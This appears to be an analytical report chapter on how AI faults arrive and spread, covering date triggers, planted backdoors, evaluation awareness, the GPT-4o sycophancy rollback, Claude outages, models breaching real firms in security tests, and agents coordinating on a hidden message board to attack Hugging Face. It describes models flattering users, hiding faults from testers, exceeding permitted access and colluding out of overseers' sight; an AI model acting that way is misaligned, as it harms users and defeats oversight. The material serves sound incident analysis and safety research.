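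When no date is stated, a model's output reflects the period its training text came from. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be "was" or "is". In 13 models, the year at which the present or future tense became more likely than the past tense was, on average, within about ten months of the end of the training data.

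When the instructions stated a different year, a small model trained to use such instructions gave that year in 94.6% of 351 trials, but its verb tenses matched the year in only 1.7%. Among the other models tested, the best result for tenses was 53.3%. So a model can answer correctly when asked for the year and still write as if it were an earlier year.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) found that many models have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training, rather than one clear end to their training data. It also found that the cutoff often differs a good deal from the release date.

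A model may also know the time but fail to use it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, allow for the passage of time when deciding to use a tool. For example, an agent should look up a share price again after an hour, but perhaps not after a second. *AgentTime* (2026) notes that agents kept failing this test even when they had timestamps.

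### One fault with three triggers

Suppose a chain of shops in Auckland, London and New York uses one model to answer customers. The model has a fault that makes it refuse every refund after a trigger occurs.

If the trigger is the date 1 January 2027 and the chain's software supplies each customer's local date, the refusals begin in Auckland and move west with midnight, reaching every time zone in about a day. London's staff have 13 hours to respond, as they did for Y2K, and within minutes they can edit the instructions to tell every copy that it is still 31 December. As with turning back a clock, the edit may fail if the real date appears elsewhere, such as in a customer's message.

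If the software supplies the UTC date, the refusals begin everywhere at once, so nobody gets a warning from further east. The chain could still have found the fault in November by giving a test copy a January date, as the FAA did when it set the clock forward on a test machine.

The trigger could also be news, such as the bankruptcy of a manufacturer whose goods the chain sells. A copy that searches the web might retrieve the story within minutes. A copy without search would receive the news when a customer mentioned it, perhaps the next day. If no customer did, the news would arrive only when the developer updated the whole fleet to a new version trained on more recent text. After the first failures, there might be hours or months to respond, but nobody could predict when later failures would occur.

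Failures caused by news would also be harder to notice than a machine that stopped at midnight. One copy can handle many separate conversations, and only those containing the news would go wrong. The chain would receive scattered complaints, some from customers who weren't entitled to a refund anyway.

### Faults that researchers planted

Researchers have deliberately trained models to respond to both dates and events as triggers. They call this kind of fault a backdoor, which is behaviour that does not appear until the model receives a particular input.

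In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the year was 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says that such behaviour survived the standard kinds of safety training. One of these is adversarial training, in which developers use inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour and then train it away. In some cases this instead taught the models to recognise their trigger more exactly, which hid the fault better.

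The experiment is good evidence that a date trigger can survive attempts to remove it, but weak evidence about whether one would arise by accident. Someone who suspected the trigger could have found it easily in 2023 by writing "2024" in the instructions.

Testers can simulate a year more easily than an event. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price and colleagues, 2024) reports that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity could distinguish events before the end of its training data from later ones with about 90% accuracy. The researchers then planted backdoors triggered by news headlines from after the training data ended. Ordinary safety training worked well against these backdoors, at least in models of modest size, but not against those with simpler triggers. A developer can test for this kind of fault before release, because some months of real headlines have usually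 appeared since the training data ended. A trigger tied to one particular future event would be much harder to test for.

Later work found a similar signal in other models. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activity of six models to detect facts that had changed since training. The classifiers scored between 0.83 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They gave opposite results for the same text on models whose training ended at different times. If a fault depended on such a signal, two versions of a model in the same office could respond differently to the same news.

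A date can even become a trigger without appearing as one in the training data. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in *Terminator 2*, using examples in which a developer searching for suspicious dates would have found none. When they told the model the year was 1984, when the first film came out, it adopted the murderous goals of the robot in that film.

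### Date effects that nobody planned

The date also changes the answers of ordinary models. Zahran and colleagues gave each of their six models 96 questions from each of four standard tests and changed only the date, using nine dates between 2024 and 2026. Changing from one of these dates to another switched a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the number of questions processed at once. Most of the switches cancelled out, so the score typically moved by only 2.3 percentage points.

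In a sense, each midnight changes the behaviour of every copy of a model that receives the date, but the changes look like noise. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine models on every date in 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics, though comparing the extremes of a whole year exaggerates the change on an ordinary night. No date was good or bad for models in general. A given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

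The answers that changed with the date were mostly low-confidence ones. The smaller Llama 3.1 model gave its chosen answer an average probability of 42% when the answer varied with the date and 84% when it didn't.

The effect also appears in commercial models. Over one week in December 2025, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on a 198-question test varied by up to 4%, or about eight answers.

Anyone using a sentinel to detect date faults in a model would have to allow for this noise. Comparing total scores would miss most of the changes, and treating every changed answer as a fault would produce false alarms every day.

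Some dates lowered models' test scores much more than others. Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million possible dates, including impossible ones such as 31 February, for those that changed the models' output most. One date in the year 3846 lowered Llama 3.1's score on one test by 36.5 points, as the model often refused to answer and questioned the date. When they kept the day at 14 July and varied the year, no year lowered its score by more than 5.2 points on either of two tests. Varying only the year would therefore have missed the fault, just as tests on 300 ordinary days can miss a fault that occurs on 29 February.

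None of the scored dates from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy. The dates 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, which computers with faulty clocks can supply, did not stand out from random dates either.

The results of safety tests also depend on the date. Zahran and colleagues collected 786 jailbreaks, prompts that had made a small Llama model give harmful answers on one date, and repeated them on eight others. On each of these dates, between 68% and 85% still worked. More than half failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all of them. An attack that fails on the day of a safety test may therefore work on another day. Yet none of the 11 widely used evaluation programs the researchers examined fixed the date by default.

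### The claim that GPT-4 slowed down in December

In December 2023 users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. One explanation was that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. A developer, Rob Lynch, tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task many times, with instructions that gave the date as either May or December. He collected 477 answers for each month. They averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% fewer. A t-test, a standard statistical test, gave a probability of less than one in four million that so large a difference would arise by chance.

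DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, considered the t-test invalid because the response lengths did not follow a bell curve. With a more suitable test, he found no significant difference. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis "not proven". OpenAI acknowledged the complaints, said the change wasn't intentional and promised to look into it.

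With 477 answers in each group, a t-test is usually reliable even if the lengths don't follow a bell curve, so Arawjo's failure to find the effect matters more than his objection to the method. How much it matters depends on how many answers he compared. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of around 640 characters in answer length, three times the difference between the months. If the lengths roughly followed a bell curve, a random December answer would have been shorter than a random May answer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the month made no difference. An experimenter would need about 140 answers for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, so a user could not have seen it by comparing a handful of answers.

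Even a real difference between two dates would not show that the model had learned to slow down for winter. In the later experiments, almost any two dates produced some differences, and these varied from model to model. To show that winter was the cause, Lynch would have needed to test other months and tasks. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no consistent rise or fall in accuracy over the year, but they did not measure response length or test GPT-4.

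### Watching a model that can recognise a test

Early warning assumes that some systems will be exposed to a fault before others and will fail visibly. Senator Bennett's First Alert plan for Y2K and Cloudflare's staged software releases both rely on this assumption. It suits accidental faults, which occur whenever their trigger is present, whether or not anyone is watching. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were deliberate and harmful, but a sentinel could also have revealed them, because they responded to the stated year and not to the presence of a tester.

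*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describe a different possibility. A model that can distinguish a test from real use might behave well in the test and differently afterwards. Because this strategic fault would depend on whether the model's inputs suggest that people are watching, the sentinel would be the copy least likely to fail.

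Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors. The researchers measured only whether models could make the distinction when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it.

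A model's answers may not reveal whether it has recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues found that the internal activity of six models differed between test prompts and ordinary conversations, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of recognising a test. They also mention an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model had so often referred to being tested.

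A model can also behave worse when it recognises a test. Li and colleagues note that it might misbehave because its actions in a simulation have no consequences, in which case the sentinel's alarm would be false.

The earlier example of 1,000 fleets shows how much a strategic fault could weaken a sentinel. A good sentinel had a 73% chance of raising an alarm about a real fault, and its silence lowered the owner's estimate of the chance of a fault from 10% to about 3%. If the model behaved well in nine out of ten cases where it would otherwise have failed under observation, the chance of an alarm would drop to about 7%, and silence would lower the owner's estimate only to 9.3%.

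Even a model with the best score Li and colleagues measured would still make mistakes. Suppose a model with a score of 0.89 misbehaved only when it judged a conversation to be real, and its standard was strict enough that it mistook just 1% of tests for real use. If its ratings of tests and of real conversations followed bell curves of equal width, it would misbehave in about 28% of real conversations. Testers would see about three failures in 300 varied tests, but they might see none if the tests were all alike, because the model would probably judge them all the same way.

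Setting the date forward exposes accidental faults, but it could also show an AI model that it is being tested. Gemini 3 had already treated a true date as a trick, and the LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that it also often mistook real use for an evaluation. A date or headline from after a model's training data may look invented even when it is real. A model could therefore behave well under next year's date because it treats the situation as a test, and testers would learn little about how it will behave when that date arrives.

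Real customers make better sentinels for a strategic fault. New Zealand was running its power stations as usual on 31 December 1999, not rehearsing. Likewise, in a staged release, conversations need not contain any sign that the model is serving the first 1% of customers. The developer would still have to find the failures among many ordinary conversations, and by then the failures would already have affected those customers.

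## AI faults spread by updates, shared test set-ups and contact between agents

Before updating ChatGPT in April 2025, OpenAI tested the new version on a small number of users. They seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it to everyone, but it started withdrawing the update four days after the release began. The fault reached each user with the update and was not triggered by a date. Releases also introduced most of the errors that affected Anthropic's Claude models that summer. In 2026, other faults reached AI models through a testing company that several developers had hired and through messages that AI agents left for one another.

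### An update that users liked

ChatGPT users send text to computers that OpenAI controls, which run the model and return an answer. This arrangement, called central hosting, lets the developer change the model for everyone. In 2025 OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, who all got the same default behaviour from the model.

The update changed a model named GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

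- **Thursday 24 April.** The release begins.
- **Friday 25 April.** The release is complete.
- **Sunday 27 April.** OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving. Late that night it changes the instructions in the system prompt.
- **Monday 28 April.** OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.

Outside the trial group, all users got the update within about a day of each other. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the fault, which was too late to protect later users by stopping the rollout.

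OpenAI has experienced staff talk with each new model before launch, and a few of them said that this one felt slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style but did not name flattery as the problem. The user trial and automated tests gave good results, but none of them measured flattery. OpenAI trusted these results over the staff's concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

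The trial was badly suited to finding this fault because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on the same kind of ratings, and suspects that this made it more agreeable. A model that flatters people tends to get good ratings, so the fault looked like an improvement in the results even though trial users had encountered it. A larger trial would probably have collected more good ratings without exposing the problem.

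OpenAI thinks the fault may have come from combining several changes that had each looked good separately. The Pentagon's repair to its spy-satellite system failed for a similar reason at the 2000 rollover, though programmers there had never tested the repair's sections together. OpenAI tested the combined model, but not for flattery.

Like Tandem in 1992, OpenAI began with a workaround: new instructions that quickly reduced much of the harm. The full withdrawal took another day. Users had no warning of the update because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it. The company has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release, and plans to let volunteers try some versions early and comment on them. Unlike a thumbs-up, a written comment can express the kind of unease that the expert testers felt.

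### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic's faults reached users much less evenly. It runs Claude on three kinds of chip, Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and customers can use it through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped:

| Fault | Began | Where it appeared | Correction |
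|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4, on all three services | Fix released on 4 September, complete on 18 September |
| Stray characters, such as Thai words in an English answer | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, on TPUs in Anthropic's own service | Reversed on 2 September |
| The model sometimes lost the most probable next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4, on TPUs in Anthropic's own service | Reversed on 4 September for Haiku and 12 September for Opus |

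The misdirected requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts. At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it shared requests among servers, and in the worst hour of 31 August the share of misdirected requests reached 16%. The share never rose above 0.18% on Amazon's service or 0.0004% on Google's. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too, so some users had repeated problems while others had none.

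Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback until late in the month. The 0.8% was in effect an accidental first stage that lasted 24 days, which would have given plenty of warning before the larger failure if anyone had found the fault.

An ordinary test would probably not have detected the fault. If a 200-question test had followed the same route as customers' requests, fewer than two questions on average would have gone to the wrong servers, a smaller effect than the normal variation in GPT-5.1's scores. Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a misdirected question might still have received a correct answer. Anthropic normally tries changes on a small group first, but this can't help much when the measurements are too noisy to show the fault.

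The uneven arrival made diagnosis harder. At Tiwai Point every control computer had stopped at midnight, which was a strong clue. Anthropic received complaints about different symptoms from users of different models, at rates that varied by service. The uneven pattern of a single fault might have pointed to particular chips or servers, but the patterns of three faults obscured one another. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change, which seemed routine. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not sent in as feedback.

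A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 for a related error had hidden the third fault. Staff removed the workaround in August because they thought they had repaired the error's cause, and the removal exposed a deeper defect in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips. Owners who set their clocks back to 1972 had taken a similar risk, because the change avoided the date defect without repairing it.

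Anthropic's status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025) reported on 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, that the company had found the causes and taken measures against each. The fix for misdirected requests did not fully reach Amazon's service until six days later.

### One testing company, several developers

Developers also hire outside companies to test their models. Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, runs exercises in which a model must retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computers. In several exercises in 2026, the models had an internet connection the developers had not intended, and the models gained access to real organisations' systems.

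Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April. Claude was told in its instructions that there was no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about this. Nobody noticed for about three months. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began reviewing the records of 141,006 test runs. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

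A Google AI model breached three real firms during a security test in May. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Irregular alerted Google at the end of July. Google confirmed the breaches publicly on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) notes that Google had been one of the few AI developers without a disclosed security lapse.

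According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta had disclosed a similar case by late August. The date of the test is less clear. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* links Irregular to Meta's case and to one at OpenAI. The OpenAI case was presumably separate from the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's own test environment.

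Anthropic's first case came somewhere between a day and two months before Google's. Most of that lead time was lost because nobody had noticed the first case. Once Anthropic started looking, it took four days to find the incidents and tell Irregular, and Irregular alerted Google within days. If somebody had read the April records promptly, Irregular could probably have closed the connection before Google's test, unless the two cases were less than about a week apart.

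Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have exposed the fault before any model ran, much as setting a clock forward exposes a date fault. Anthropic includes careful validation of internet access among the measures that might have prevented the incidents. Reading a sample of records would have been a poor way to find the fault, since only six of the 141,006 runs reached a real organisation and a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including one. Reports from the organisations were not a reliable warning either, as neither of the first two that Anthropic contacted had detected anything.

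This fault could affect all the models even if their developers shared no code, but the results depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real. Mythos 5 considered this possibility but returned to treating everything as a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which was correct. A newer Anthropic model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, and Google says that Gemini did too. Anthropic cautions that its three cases were not a controlled comparison. Even so, someone who watched only the newest model would have underestimated how serious the effects of the open connection could be.

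From July onwards, a warning passed from one company to the next. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, Anthropic told Irregular, and Irregular told Google, all in about ten days. The warning spread even though the faults differed. OpenAI's models had got past controls, while Anthropic's had used a connection that was already open. The universities that ran the Michigan Terminal System apparently did not treat the hospital failures of 1989 as a warning about their own software.

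Google said that its case did not warrant public disclosure because it had caused no harm. But other developers can learn from a report what to check in their own systems. Seven weeks before Google's confirmation, Anthropic had urged them to review their own tests, so Google's silence probably did them little harm. If Google had been the first to find the fault, the same policy could have left other developers exposed for longer.

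### How the Hugging Face attack spread

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to do this. They were supposed to work separately, but they had found a way to leave one another messages.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) dates the first message on the main message board to the evening of 8 July, UTC. Fifty-three agents had posted there after three hours, and 76 after six. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

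In the first three hours 53 agents posted, but only 23 more joined in the next three, whereas early in an epidemic each new case would be expected to produce several more. Many later arrivals came from new groups of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The usual trigger therefore seems to have been a hopeless task combined with a message from another agent.

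The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% early on 11 July to over 90% by the afternoon. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined in; many of the others were presumably not active at the time. Some agents refused, and a few tried to obstruct the attack.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators. The attack was therefore already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The investigators don't know why the agents stopped.

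People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before this. The company's technical report and its summary give the following sequence:

- **Late May.** An internal team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** An alert leads staff to a test whose agents are using the board. The staff on call advise that the test can continue.
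- **5 July.** Another alert follows an outage. OpenAI rebuilds the affected service, which also erases the board, and resumes testing on 7 July.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible.
- **19 July.** A new alert at OpenAI leads to a wider investigation.
- **20 July.** OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a report that Hugging Face had ended the attack two days after detecting it, so Hugging Face responded before OpenAI realised its own agents were involved.

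The first sign came about six weeks before the attack, the June alert two weeks before it, and the 5 July alert six days before it. Somebody noticed each time, but OpenAI did not make a decision that would have prevented the attack. OpenAI says that the leaders responding in July did not understand how significant the message board was. Erasing the board removed its messages, but the agents still tended to create one. Agents that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed built a new one within about a day of the restart.

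OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The system was not running on these tests. The claim is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident, and the outside investigators had no remit to check it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the monitor had raised the alarm at the board's first message, a pause 30 minutes later would have come before most of the first 53 agents had posted.

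The evidence about the missed signs comes mainly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all the records they examined date from 7 July or later. The May signs came before both start dates.

The investigators also faced a shared fault. They had far too many records to read, so they analysed them with agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model used by about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. A different developer's model might have had different weaknesses and so been a better check.

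OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". One of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, agreed and thought it might be the last. But the agents in July had been running without many of the usual safeguards, so their behaviour was an imperfect guide to that of the copies customers use. When OpenAI later ran the test with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

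### Who knows the order in advance

In 1999 anybody with a map of time zones could work out when a fault tied to local midnight would arrive. The AI faults followed orders that fewer people could see:

| Route | What set the order | Who could know it beforehand | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local clock, 1999 | The offset from UTC | Everyone | 13 hours from New Zealand to London |
| Release, GPT-4o | The developer's schedule | The developer | About a day between the first users and the last |
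| Shared surroundings, Irregular's tests | The dates of the tests | Irregular, and each customer for its own tests | From a day to two months between Anthropic's first case and Google's |
| Contact, Hugging Face attack | Which agents found the board, and when | Nobody | A little over two days from the main board's first message to the attack |

A developer can change its release schedule, whereas nobody could change when midnight arrived. OpenAI could have left a week between Thursday's first users and the rest. A testing company's customers depend on it to tell them about faults in a shared test set-up, since it knows who they all are. Irregular was in much the same position as Tandem and NCR had been, and it passed on the news quickly once it learned of a problem.

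An early failure calls for a different response when agents can contact each other. A computer that failed in Auckland did no harm to one in London, so engineers could leave it running while they looked for the cause. An agent that posts on a shared message board can draw in other agents for as long as it runs, so staff should stop the agents first and work out the cause afterwards, even if some alarms turn out to be false. The advice on 27 June to let the test continue would have been more reasonable for a fault that stayed within one copy.

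### One correction for every copy

Responding to a fault takes fewer steps when the software is hosted centrally. In 1992 Tandem had to find its customers, explain the workaround and rely on each operator to apply it. After the CrowdStrike failure, technicians had to visit machines. OpenAI could change ChatGPT's instructions late on a Sunday night without visiting any machines or asking any of its 500 million users to do anything.

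The same control let OpenAI deliver the faulty update to everyone by Friday. A Tandem customer in London could move the clock without waiting for the manufacturer, but a ChatGPT user could not restore the old model and had to wait for OpenAI to recognise the fault. When a developer publishes a model for others to download, neither a bad update nor a correction can reach every copy at once.

Even a central correction takes time, and it can miss copies that the developer does not know about. OpenAI spread its GPT-4o withdrawal over 24 hours to avoid causing new problems, a sensible precaution given that Microsoft's rushed repair in 2012 caused new problems in seven clusters. Anthropic needed two weeks to apply one fix to every service that offered Claude. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible, but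 it then found another version still in use and stopped it on 29 July.

### Reporting faults between companies

After the attack, METR called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Anthropic was also arranging for METR to review its cases. OpenAI published a new incident-reporting framework and six previously undisclosed examples of model misbehaviour in the same week that Google confirmed its breaches.

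These arrangements could help other developers recognise a fault, but only if companies report it soon enough. In 1999, telephone companies could enter faults in a shared database anonymously. Irregular's customers could have used a similar arrangement to share the fact that test machines were connected to the internet, without identifying the developer or the organisations its model had reached. Somebody would still have had to find the connection in April.
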